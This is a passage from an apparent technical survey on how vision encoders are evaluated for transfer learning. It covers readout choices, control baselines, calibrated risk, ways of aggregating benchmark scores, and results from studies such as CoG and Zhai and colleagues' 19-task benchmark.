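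Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the representations in an animal classification task. Representations of images from the training source moved by 0.0188 on average, and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. The starting readout had a much clearer effect, as fitting the linear probe first made the movement about 20 times smaller.

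These experiments changed the images but not the task, and the theory assumes good pretrained features, which an encoder may lack for a new kind of task. Even so, the mechanism limits what we can conclude from a fine-tuned network's score. A network fine-tuned on KITTI could score well on other KITTI frames and still misjudge distances in footage from another car.

### When another readout picks another winner

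Several studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the readout and kept the encoders the same. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) used puzzles in which the solver sees six images that follow a rule and six that break it, then decides which group a new image belongs to. The probe averaged the representations of each group and assigned the new image to the group with the closer average. The study ran this probe on the image encoders of eight vision-language models and compared the results with each model's own answers. Most models did no better than the probe.

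One of them, Phi, answered 59.0% of the puzzles correctly when the images alternated with text, while the probe reached 84.0%. With the images grouped by category at the end of the prompt, Phi reached 79.4%. Vompa and colleagues then trained a few extra vectors to add after the prompt, a method that can't change the image representations, and Phi's accuracy rose to 94.2%. A tester who relied on either the original model or the probe alone would have underestimated how much usable information Phi's image representation held. Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model, beat its probe without any tuning, by 93.6% to 86.8%.

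The readout can also change which encoder looks better. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, trained three encoders of the same design on the same 92 million image-text pairs. Two used contrastive objectives like CLIP's, and the third, LeVLJEPA, learned by predicting the text's representation from the image's and vice versa. The contrastive encoders did better on zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled examples. All three scored about the same on linear probes. LeVLJEPA did best when the readout used every patch, both to label regions of an image and to provide input to a frozen language model.

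Video has a similar problem, because a readout can take the frames separately or together. *W2Rep* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. One readout encoded eight frames separately and averaged the results. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so this readout can't use the order of events to tell opening a box from closing it. The other readout encoded the same eight frames together.

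| Encoder | Frames separately | Frames together | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2Rep | 12.64% | 25.38% | 58.77% |
| VideoMAE | 8.98% | 24.27% | 55.16% |

W2Rep led by 3.66 points when the frames were read separately and by 1.11 when they were read together. Its developers trained it partly to produce useful features from single images, so reading frames separately suits it. VideoMAE learned from whole clips, so reading its frames one at a time misses much of what it learned.

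*AVA-Bench* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on 14 visual abilities, including counting and judging distance. Using a language model with 0.5 billion parameters as the readout produced much the same ranking of encoders as using one with 7 billion, with about an eighth of the computation.

Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, got a less reassuring result with robot-control models. They attached four frozen encoders to a model with 450 million parameters and to one with 3.3 billion, trained only a small connector, and measured the error in the predicted arm movements. On the small model, SigLIP had the lowest error on both the spatial and the object tasks. On the large one, DINOv2 was narrowly best on the spatial tasks, with an error of 0.0256 against 0.0267, and the object tasks were nearly a tie. RepViT was worst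 in every case. The two robot models differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause, and with two or three runs per combination the small differences are uncertain. Together with Mai and colleagues' result, this suggests that a small readout can identify a poor encoder but is less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

A vision encoder's linear-probe score predicts only moderately well how a multimodal language model using that encoder will perform. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 210 systems, pairing each of 70 encoders with each of three language models. The rank correlation between an encoder's linear-probe score and the system's average on eleven tests was between 0.48 and 0.59, and nearest-neighbour scores did about as well. Marks and colleagues had found a higher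 correlation, 0.85, between linear probes on ImageNet and results on other datasets, but all their target tasks involved naming things, with a nearest-neighbour, linear or fine-tuned readout. A linear probe on ImageNet therefore seems a much better guide to standard transfer than to performance on a new kind of question with a new kind of readout.

### The number of labels

The ranking of representations also depends on the number of labelled target examples. Whitney and colleagues compared three ways of representing handwritten digits: the raw pixels, a network trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild images) trained on the digits. They fitted the same kind of readout to each representation, using different numbers of labels. The loss in the table is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the readout assigns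 to the correct digit, so lower is better.

| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

The autoencoder was best with 60 labels and worst with 31,936, when even raw pixels beat it. Because the ranking of representations can change with the number of labels, a score at a single number is not enough to compare them. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the loss that counts as success and reporting how many labels each representation needs to reach it. This also avoids ranking representations before any of them has succeeded. With 60 labels, none of the three had reached a loss of 0.1.

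The number of labels also affects the choice between a probe and fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which linear probes could beat fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all eleven datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class. Marks and colleagues found that results from fine-tuning on a small part of ImageNet predicted fine-tuned results on other datasets better than results from fine-tuning on all of it. They suggest this is partly because the other datasets were also small.

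### Choosing a readout for a claim of strong transfer

Strong transfer is a claim about the representation, so the encoder should stay frozen for the main score. A linear probe is the best default because the readout contributes little to a good score. The tester should choose the number of labels in advance or, better, report scores for several label counts.

When a linear probe fails, it is hard to tell why, which is the main reason to report a second readout. Nearest neighbours would add little, since Marks and colleagues found that they ranked encoders on ImageNet almost exactly as linear probes did, with a correlation of 0.99. A small attention readout with a non-linear layer is more useful because it can find information that is confined to a few patches or that a weighted sum can't extract, and it still leaves the encoder unchanged. The tester should also fit the linear probe and the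 attention readout to an untrained copy of the encoder, to see how much the readouts can learn by themselves.

Suppose the linear probe fails to judge distance in driving frames and the attention readout succeeds. If the attention readout fails on the untrained copy of the encoder, the trained representation probably holds distance in a form the linear probe can't read. If it does nearly as well on the untrained copy, the readout has learned the task mostly by itself, and its success isn't evidence of transfer. If both readouts fail on the trained encoder, the tester can conclude only that these readouts couldn't recover distance with that many labels.

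Fine-tuning can instead test whether pretraining helps a network learn to judge distance. To show that it does, the tester should fit the linear probe first, then fine-tune from there, and include test frames from a second car.

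## Baselines and scores

A fitted readout's score, such as 90% accuracy, is hard to interpret alone. It is excellent on a task with 1,000 equally common classes, where a guess would be right about once in 1,000 tries. But if 90% of the images belong to one class, a program that always names that class does just as well.

*Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* (Atanov, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and a real one. Kotar and colleagues (2021) had compared pretrained encoders on estimating depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image. Atanov and colleagues compared the published errors with another group's figure for guessing and found that none of the encoders had done meaningfully better than a guess.

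### Three controls

Atanov and colleagues recommend reporting three controls with every transfer result.

A blind guess gives the same answer for every image, and the tester picks the answer with the lowest average error. For classification, that is the most common class. For depth, it is the median depth if the score is the absolute error, and the mean depth if the score is the squared error.

The from-scratch network shows how far the same design and the same labelled target images go without any pretraining.

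Maximal supervision estimates the lowest error anyone could expect. The tester trains a network from scratch on as many labelled target images as possible. Atanov and colleagues used 1.2 million for their depth task. Some error would remain even with unlimited data, because some labels are ambiguous and networks and training methods have limits.

### Calibrated risk

Let R be a network's average error on the test images. The controls can turn R into a score on a common scale, where a blind guess gets 1 and maximal supervision gets 0. A linear scale has the form cR = aR + b, so a and b have to satisfy

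a·R_blind + b = 1 and a·R_max + b = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 1 / (R_blind − R_max), and the second then gives b = −a·R_max. The result is the calibrated risk:

cR = (R − R_max) / (R_blind − R_max).

Changing the units does not change the score. For example, measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100.

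To find what pretraining contributed, the tester computes cR for the pretrained network and for the from-scratch network, and takes the relative improvement:

(cR_scratch − cR) / cR_scratch = (R_scratch − R) / (R_scratch − R_max).

R_blind cancels out. The relative improvement is the share of the from-scratch network's avoidable error that pretraining removed.

The two invented tasks in this table are depth estimation and classifying the object in a picture as one of ten equally common kinds.

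| | Depth (invented) | Naming (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a blind guess | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Error with maximal supervision | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error from scratch | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Error with pretraining | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Calibrated risk from scratch | 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 | 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 |
| Calibrated risk with pretraining | 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 | 0.07/0.85 = 0.082 |
| Relative improvement | 50% | 53% |

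Pretraining removed about half of the from-scratch network's avoidable error on both depth and naming, so the benefits were similar. Raw error fell almost twice as much on depth (0.15, compared with 0.08 on naming) because the from-scratch network had twice as much avoidable error on that task (0.30, compared with 0.15).

The calibrated risk is still worth reporting because it measures how good the final network is. A drop from 0.98 to 0.90 may be a real gain from pretraining, but the network is still barely better than guessing.

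The relative improvement depends heavily on the estimate of R_max. In the invented naming task, a tester with fewer labelled images might estimate R_max at 0.10 instead of 0.05, which would raise the improvement from 53% to 80% with no change in either network. Atanov and colleagues had a similar problem with CIFAR-100, which is too small to give a good estimate of R_max. With enough labels, their pretrained networks beat the maximal-supervision network and so got negative calibrated risks. The researchers argue that comparisons between pretraining methods on that task are still valid.

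Comparing tasks also requires assuming that a task's error is proportional to how bad the answers are, which Atanov and colleagues acknowledge may be false. For example, halving the avoidable error in depth estimation may be more useful to a robot than halving it in naming.

### Scores across training-set sizes

The benefit of pretraining usually shrinks as the number of labelled target images grows, so Atanov and colleagues recommend testing at several training-set sizes. These should range from sets so small that the from-scratch network performs close to guessing, up to sets large enough that it approaches the maximal-supervision baseline.

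Two graphs show the results. The first plots calibrated risk against the number of labelled images, with one curve for the pretrained network and one for the from-scratch network. The second plots the pretrained network's calibrated risk against the from-scratch network's at the same number of labelled images. The diagonal on this graph represents the from-scratch network, and a useful encoder's curve lies below it. The invented depth result would be the point (0.75, 0.375), where the pretrained network has half the from-scratch network's risk.

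The calibrated cumulative improvement (CCI) summarises the second graph as the area between the encoder's curve and the diagonal, divided by the area under the diagonal. If pretraining halves the avoidable error at every size, the curve is y = x/2. The area between it and the diagonal is then 1/4, the area under the diagonal is 1/2, and the CCI is 0.5. An encoder that matched maximal supervision at every size would score 1, and one that made no difference would score 0. A negative CCI means pretraining did more harm than good over the range, which is a case of negative transfer.

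If s is the from-scratch network's calibrated risk and r(s) is the relative improvement at that point, the definition works out as

CCI = 2 ∫ s·r(s) ds, for s from 0 to 1.

An improvement at s = 0.8 therefore counts four times as much as the same improvement at s = 0.2. This favours encoders that help when labels are scarce, which is usually when people want transfer. But very different encoders can get the same CCI. An encoder that removes two-thirds of the avoidable error when s is above 0.5, and none below that, also scores 0.5.

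Another measure, which Atanov and colleagues credit to Newell and Deng (2020), is the share of labels that pretraining saves. If a pretrained network reaches some error with 1,000 labelled images and a from-scratch network needs 4,000 to match it, pretraining has saved 75% of the labels. This measure is easy to explain and needs neither a blind guess nor an estimate of R_max. However, it has no exact value if the from-scratch network never matches the pretrained network's error with the data available.

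The meaning of the saving in labels also depends on the comparison network. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) found that their largest network could match a baseline with 38% fewer labelled mammograms, 59% fewer chest X-rays or 70% fewer skin photographs. The baseline was a smaller network already pretrained on ImageNet, so these savings come from more pretraining and a larger network, and do not measure the benefit of pretraining over none.

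### Naming things against judging every pixel

Atanov and colleagues tested their measures on ResNet-50 encoders and five target tasks, fine-tuning the encoder for each task. Three of the tasks were image classification on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. The other two were predicting the depth and the surface normal (the direction the surface faces) at every pixel of an indoor photograph.

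Two contrastive encoders, SwAV and MoCo v2, beat training from scratch on all five tasks and at every size. Among all the methods tested, though, the best results were notably better on naming than on the pixel tasks, and the choice of pretraining method mattered more for naming. For example, an older method that trains a network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images fell well behind the contrastive encoders on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but did about as well on depth and surface normals. Atanov and colleagues suggest that researchers have developed pretraining methods mainly with naming in mind.

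Little of this was strong transfer. For the pixel tasks, Atanov and colleagues used versions of SwAV and MoCo v2 trained on Taskonomy, the collection of indoor photographs that also supplied the test images, because these worked better than the ImageNet versions. These tests were therefore cross-task transfer at most. An encoder trained on ImageNet's labels, however, was tested on both a new task type and a new dataset for depth and surface normals, and it performed about as well as the contrastive encoders.

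### A baseline that changed the conclusion

By 2019 most researchers building medical-imaging networks started from ImageNet weights. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helped by comparing these networks with the same networks trained from scratch. The tasks were detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs and diagnosing five conditions from chest X-rays. Each dataset had around 200,000 images.

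On the retina photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% when trained from scratch, so little of its score can be attributed to transfer. A network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8% either way. On the X-rays, ImageNet weights raised scores for some conditions and lowered them for others, but the differences were usually small compared with the variation between runs.

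Raghu and colleagues then cut the retina training set to 5,000 images, where pretraining should matter more. ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from scratch and 94.6% with ImageNet weights, a gain of 2.4 points. But a smaller network scored 93.6% from scratch, only 1.0 point below the pretrained ResNet-50, so much of the apparent gain came from choosing a network too large for the data.

Pretraining made training faster. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 91% after about 8,000 steps with ImageNet weights and about 69,000 without. Part of this speed-up came from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than the features they had learned. Raghu and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights in each layer, which keeps the scale but destroys the features. Networks initialised this way also trained much faster than those with ordinary random weights.

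Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five datasets with four network designs, two convolutional and two transformers. The table gives the best score among the four designs trained from scratch and the best score among the four starting from ImageNet weights.

| Images | Number | Measure | Best from scratch | Best pretrained |
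|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 3,700 | Kappa | 0.845 | 0.906 |
| Mammograms | 10,200 | AUC | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| Skin lesions | 25,300 | Recall | 0.668 | 0.833 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,300 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.805 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,700 | AUC | 0.956 | 0.968 |

(Kappa is agreement with the doctors' grades beyond what chance would produce, and recall is the share of true cases that the network finds.)

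Pretraining clearly helped on the three smaller datasets and made little difference on the two larger ones. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that Raghu and colleagues' result was an isolated case, obtained with convolutional networks on a large dataset dissimilar to ImageNet. The two larger datasets were also the least similar to ImageNet by Matsoukas and colleagues' measure, so results on these five datasets can't fully separate the effects of size and similarity.

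The transformers gained more from pretraining than the convolutional networks, partly because they did badly without it. On chest X-rays, pretraining raised the score of a transformer called DeiT-S from 0.740 to 0.792. This is a large gain by the usual comparison of the same network with and without pretraining, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.796 when trained from scratch.

The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on how long the from-scratch baseline trains. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning*, pretrained networks on 114,000 head-and-neck scans and tested them on outlining organs, blood vessels and lesions in 12 datasets. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 100. The best pretrained network averaged 70.91 after 150 epochs of fine-tuning, where an epoch is a fixed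 number of training steps. The same network trained from scratch averaged 68.44 after 150 epochs and 70.47 after 1,000. Pretraining raised the average by 2.47 points when both networks trained equally long on the target datasets, and by 0.44 points when the from-scratch network trained nearly seven times as long.

A network trained from scratch may need different settings from a pretrained one. *Revisiting MAE pre-training for 3D medical image segmentation* (2024) therefore compares its pretrained networks with two networks trained from scratch, one that shares their settings and one whose settings a program chooses separately for each dataset.

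Some recent claims rest on looser comparisons. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, report that pretraining raised accuracy by 5.18 to 18.41 points on four retinal tasks. Each figure is the difference between the average accuracy of eight or nine pretrained networks and that of four networks trained from scratch, with one run per network. When each network is compared with its own from-scratch version, the gains varied widely between networks. On grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), SwinV2-tiny gained 20.25 points and ConvNeXtV2-tiny gained 4.16.

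### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark with many target tasks usually gives each encoder a single score, and the averaging method can decide which encoder ranks first. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) showed this in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using published scores on Zhai and colleagues' 19 tasks. The top two networks had mean accuracies of 68.0% and 67.6%. When Longjohn and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, the two swapped places. A network trained only to predict how far an image had been rotated came sixth by mean accuracy, at 60.4%, but had the third-best average rank across tasks among the top six.

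Tasks with large differences in score have the most influence on a comparison of mean accuracy. In Wald and colleagues' results, their main network design averaged 70.47 and an older standard design averaged 68.00 when both trained from scratch for 1,000 epochs. On one dataset, where the task was to outline the walls of the carotid arteries, they scored 71.57 and 46.19. Without that dataset, the gap between the averages shrinks from 2.47 points to 0.38.

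Average ranks avoid this problem. They also work when tasks have different measures, which is why *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses them. But ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. If one network scores 0.1 points higher than another on three tasks and 20 points lower on a fourth, it has the better average rank, although its mean score is about 5 points lower.

Networks can score almost the same on an easy task. On Guo and colleagues' crop leaves, for example, the pretrained networks scored within two points of one another once they had enough labels. Such a task barely affects how the networks compare in a plain average. But if the tester rescales each task's scores from 0 for the worst network to 1 for the best, those two points count as much as a thirty-point gap on another task. Ranking the networks on each task has the same effect.

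Relative improvement is also unstable on easy tasks. Suppose a third invented task has an error of 0.03 from scratch, 0.02 with pretraining and 0.005 with maximal supervision, so the improvement is 0.010/0.025, or 40%. If the test set has 1,000 images, ten more mistakes by the pretrained network would reduce this to 0%, and ten fewer would raise it to 80%. Either change would move the average over the three invented tasks by about 13 percentage points.

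When most networks score about equally well on a task, one remedy is to remove that task before comparing them. *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, leaves out EuroSAT because most well-trained networks exceed 98% on it. Another remedy is to give two networks different ranks only when the difference between them is statistically significant, as *BrainWideBench* (2026) does for recordings of brain activity.

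Simumba and colleagues also specify how to average scores across datasets. The tester fine-tunes the network on each dataset five times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The tester then rescales the scores using fixed best and worst values, so that adding a new network doesn't change other networks' results. Next, the tester combines the scores by taking their interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. The tester repeats this on 100 random resamples of the five runs to get an average and a standard deviation.

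The interquartile mean varies less from sample to sample than the ordinary mean, according to *GEO-Bench* (2023), the earlier version of the benchmark. But it is a poor choice for a claim of strong transfer, because it could leave out the scores that show an encoder failing completely on the few tasks of a new kind.

The resulting standard deviation measures variation between training runs. Longjohn and colleagues' intervals, such as 67.8% to 68.1% for the leading network, measure uncertainty from the choice of test images. Neither measures how much the average would change with a different set of tasks, which matters more if the claim is about new tasks in general. A tester can estimate this by resampling the tasks as well.

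Grouping the tasks by type shows differences that an overall average hides. Of the 14 networks that Simumba and colleagues tested, Clay-V1 came first on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel and ninth on classification. Wald and colleagues found that the best pretraining method for outlining was among the worst for diagnosis. A claim of strong transfer should therefore rest on an average over strong-transfer tasks alone, with each task's score and controls listed beside it.

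That often leaves only a few tasks. If three tasks had relative improvements of 50%, 53% and −10%, the average would be 31% with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. More training runs would do little to reduce that error, so the tester would need more tasks.

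## What visual representations transfer, from new classes to new tasks

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested enough networks on enough targets to show how transfer changes as the target becomes less like the source task. Better encoders have since replaced nearly all the ones they used, and some of their conclusions no longer hold.

### New classes at a measured distance

*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoG, a benchmark that changes only the classes. The full ImageNet collection has about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 classes, and CoG takes its unseen classes from those outside the usual 1,000. The photographs share the same sources and labelling process, so a drop in accuracy should come from the change in classes.

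The full collection follows WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings in which "tiger cat" lies under "cat" and everything lies under "entity". Sariyildiz and colleagues dropped any class that contains one of the 1,000 ("cat", for example, because "tiger cat" is among them), all classes of people, and classes with fewer than 782 images. After a few more exclusions, 5,146 classes remained. They measured the similarity of two classes c₁ and c₂ as

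sim(c₁, c₂) = 2·IC(a) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂)),

where a is the most specific class that contains both. The information content IC(c) is −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of the hierarchy's classes that lie under c.

Suppose the hierarchy has 10,000 classes, and c₁ and c₂ each cover only themselves. With base-10 logarithms, each has an information content of 4. If the smallest group containing both has 100 classes, its information content is 2 and the similarity is (2 × 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If only "entity" contains both, the similarity is 0.

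Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked unseen classes by their similarity to the closest of the 1,000 ImageNet classes used in training, and formed five levels of 1,000 classes each, from L1 (most similar) to L5 (least similar). Each level has about 1.1 million training images, nearly as many as ImageNet. They then froze 31 published encoders and fitted a linear readout to each one on each level. The table gives some of the accuracies listed in the appendix to *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*.

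| Encoder | Trained classes | L1 | L3 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training on labels | 75.8% | 67.9% | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.3% | 64.8% | 54.7% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50 with DINO, no labels | 74.8% | 71.1% | 63.2% | 57.6% |
| DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size | 79.6% | 69.0% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| DeiT-B distilled, a transformer 3.7 times larger | 84.2% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 57.5% |

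All 31 encoders lost accuracy between the trained classes and L5. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 23.8 points, while the same network trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that learns from images without labels, lost 17.2. The DINO network was one point behind the ordinary one on the trained classes but 5.6 points ahead on L5, where it matched a much larger transformer.

CutMix pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels to match. It improved accuracy on the trained classes by 2.5 points but reduced it on L5 by 6.2. Three other methods that alter the labels during training had much the same effect. DeiT-S was 3.8 points ahead of ResNet-50 on the trained classes and slightly behind on L5. Choosing encoders by ImageNet score would therefore have favoured several that were worse on distant classes.

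To check whether distant classes are simply harder to tell apart with any encoder, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary ResNet-50 on each level and compared it with the frozen version. The frozen version fell further behind as the levels became more distant, so part of the drop comes from the representation. The size of the drop also depends on how one measures distance. When they regrouped the same 5,000 classes by the similarity of their written descriptions, the far levels became noticeably easier.

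The label-trained encoder's advantage on its trained classes was largest with few examples. With one labelled image per class, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 45.0% on those classes and DINO scored 23.6%, but on L5 they scored 12.2% and 12.6%. With 16 images per class on L5, DINO led by 38.2% to 33.8%. Training on labels had made the 1,000 classes easy to separate, but this helped very little with classes far from them.

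CLIP also held up well, falling from 73.4% to 56.7%, but Sariyildiz and colleagues could not rule out that its web training images included the unseen classes. The problem is worse for DINOv2, a 2023 successor to DINO, because its training data includes all of the larger ImageNet, which contains CoG's classes.

### New datasets

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) tested what most researchers then assumed, that a network that was better on ImageNet would also be better on other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet under the same settings, reaching accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. Their 12 target datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and general objects, and each had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. On each target dataset, they fitted a linear readout to the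 frozen encoder, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same design from scratch.

Averaging accuracy across datasets of different difficulty can mislead, because a one-point gain means more at 96% than at 50%. Kornblith and colleagues therefore used the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. Equal increases in log odds multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5, and so does a rise from 96% to 97.3%, from 24 to 36.

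Across the 16 networks, the correlation between log odds on ImageNet and average log odds on the 12 targets was 0.99 for frozen encoders, 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.55 for networks trained from scratch. For the networks trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29, which was not statistically significant, on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images. So part of the benefit of a better ImageNet network came from its design rather than its ImageNet weights.

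The 0.99 correlation depended on the matched training settings. When Kornblith and colleagues first used the networks' published weights with frozen encoders, the correlation was low and not significant. They traced this to four choices in how the developers had trained some of the networks: label smoothing (training a network to put slightly less than full confidence in the right label), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), an extra readout attached partway through the network, and the omission of a scaling step. Together these changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on frozen transfer was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the properly trained networks. Like CutMix in the later CoG results, they helped slightly with the trained classes but made the representation worse for others. Their effect on transfer was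 much smaller after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the advantage was small on two of the datasets. The best network, Inception v4, scored 93.3% on 196 models of car after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On aircraft models it scored 89.0% after fine-tuning and 88.8% from scratch. ImageNet's training set has more photographs of cars than the car dataset does (12,455 against 8,144), but ImageNet sorts them into only ten broad kinds, so a network can classify them without learning what distinguishes one year's model from the next. On aircraft, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class.

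Pretraining still saved time. Fine-tuned networks came close to their best accuracy after 26 passes through the training data on average, while networks trained from scratch needed 444.

Like ImageNet, all 12 target datasets came from the web, usually through searches of photo-sharing sites or search engines. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the test on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and searched widely for the best settings for each. The table covers the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the average rise in the target score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each extra point on ImageNet.

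| Target | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about three points higher on the protein images, one point higher on the camera traps, and half a point higher or less on the other four datasets.

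Two differences in method could account for some of the contrast with the earlier result. Fang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each dataset, whereas the 2019 study averaged over 12, which removes much of the noise. They also left out the weakest networks, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. But the 2019 networks covered a similar range, and when Fang and colleagues applied their procedure to CIFAR-10, one of the web datasets, they again found a strong correlation. The type of dataset therefore seems to matter.

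A flat line can also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. That is the likely reason for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. It doesn't explain the eye-disease result, because that task still had room for improvement. The winning entry in a public competition on that dataset scored 0.936 for agreement with the doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues gained at least 0.03 by adding training images, enlarging the inputs and varying the images more during training. With those changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

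The choice of score mattered too. On melanoma, the trend was stronger when Fang and colleagues used accuracy instead of AUC.

They also fine-tuned several CLIP encoders. The large ViT-L/14 beat every ImageNet-trained network on four of the six datasets. To separate the effect of CLIP's training data from that of model size, they compared networks of the same design. The extra data helped on the camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but not consistently on the other datasets, and it did not restore the close relationship found in 2019.

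### New tasks

Every target task so far has been to identify the kind of thing an image shows. Eight of the 19 tasks of Zhai and colleagues require something else, and they use images unlike ImageNet's, most of them computer-generated. Networks have to count objects, locate a shape, estimate its angle or the camera's height, judge distances, or predict how long a simulated player will take to reach an object in a maze. These eight are strong-transfer tasks for an encoder trained on ImageNet. Of the other 11, seven use ordinary photographs and four use satellite, aerial or medical images.

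Zhai and colleagues compared 18 algorithms, all with networks similar to ResNet-50 and 1,000 labelled images per task. In the main comparison, they tried only four combinations of settings for each task. Training from scratch averaged 42.1% accuracy, the best self-supervised method, rotation prediction, averaged 59.6%, and training on ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6%. Training with labels for only a tenth of ImageNet averaged 61.6%, and adding the rotation task raised this to 64.8%.

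They then searched much more widely for good settings for the strongest methods and the from-scratch network. The from-scratch average rose to 59.2% and the label-trained average to 71.2%, which cut the apparent benefit of pretraining from 23.5 points to 12.0. Averaging the per-task results from this second comparison by group shows where the benefit came from. The last column adds a self-supervised objective, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same photograph.

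| Group | Tasks | From scratch | ImageNet labels | Labels and self-supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 7 | 49.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| Satellite, aerial and medical images | 4 | 75.4% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Counting, position, angle and distance | 8 | 59.8% | 64.6% | 67.5% |

Pretraining on ImageNet labels raised scores by 22.1 points on ordinary photographs, 8.9 on specialised images and 4.8 on the new kinds of question. The starting score was higher on specialised images, which left fewer errors to remove. Pretraining removed 36% of them, compared with 44% of the errors on photographs and 12% on the new questions.

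Much of the poor result in the last group comes from one task, estimating the camera's height above a toy. The label-trained network scored 57.8% on it and the from-scratch network 79.1%, a clear case of negative transfer. Without that task, the group's average gain would be 8.6 points. Combining label training with self-supervision helped mostly with counting, where it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 96.4%.

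In the main comparison, self-supervised methods did far worse than supervised ones on photographs, about as well on specialised images, and slightly better on the eight new questions taken together. Zhai and colleagues suggest that training on labels teaches a network to ignore things such as position, which the new questions depend on.

On the specialised images and the new questions, more labels helped more than any pretraining. With the full training sets, the from-scratch network reached 99.8% on counting and 94.0% on camera height. Judging the distance to a vehicle was an exception because its dataset is small, and the from-scratch network reached 68.4% while the network pretrained with labels reached 81.0%.

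These scores come from fine-tuned networks. With a frozen encoder and a linear readout, the label-trained network's average fell from 65.6% to 57.3%, and the ranking changed. An encoder from an image-generating network scored 43.3%, ahead of two self-supervised methods that beat it easily after fine-tuning. Networks trained on a tenth of the labels plus self-supervision trailed the fully label-trained network by one or two points after fine-tuning and by four or five with the linear readout. Fine-tuning and the linear readout agreed least on the specialised images and the new questions.

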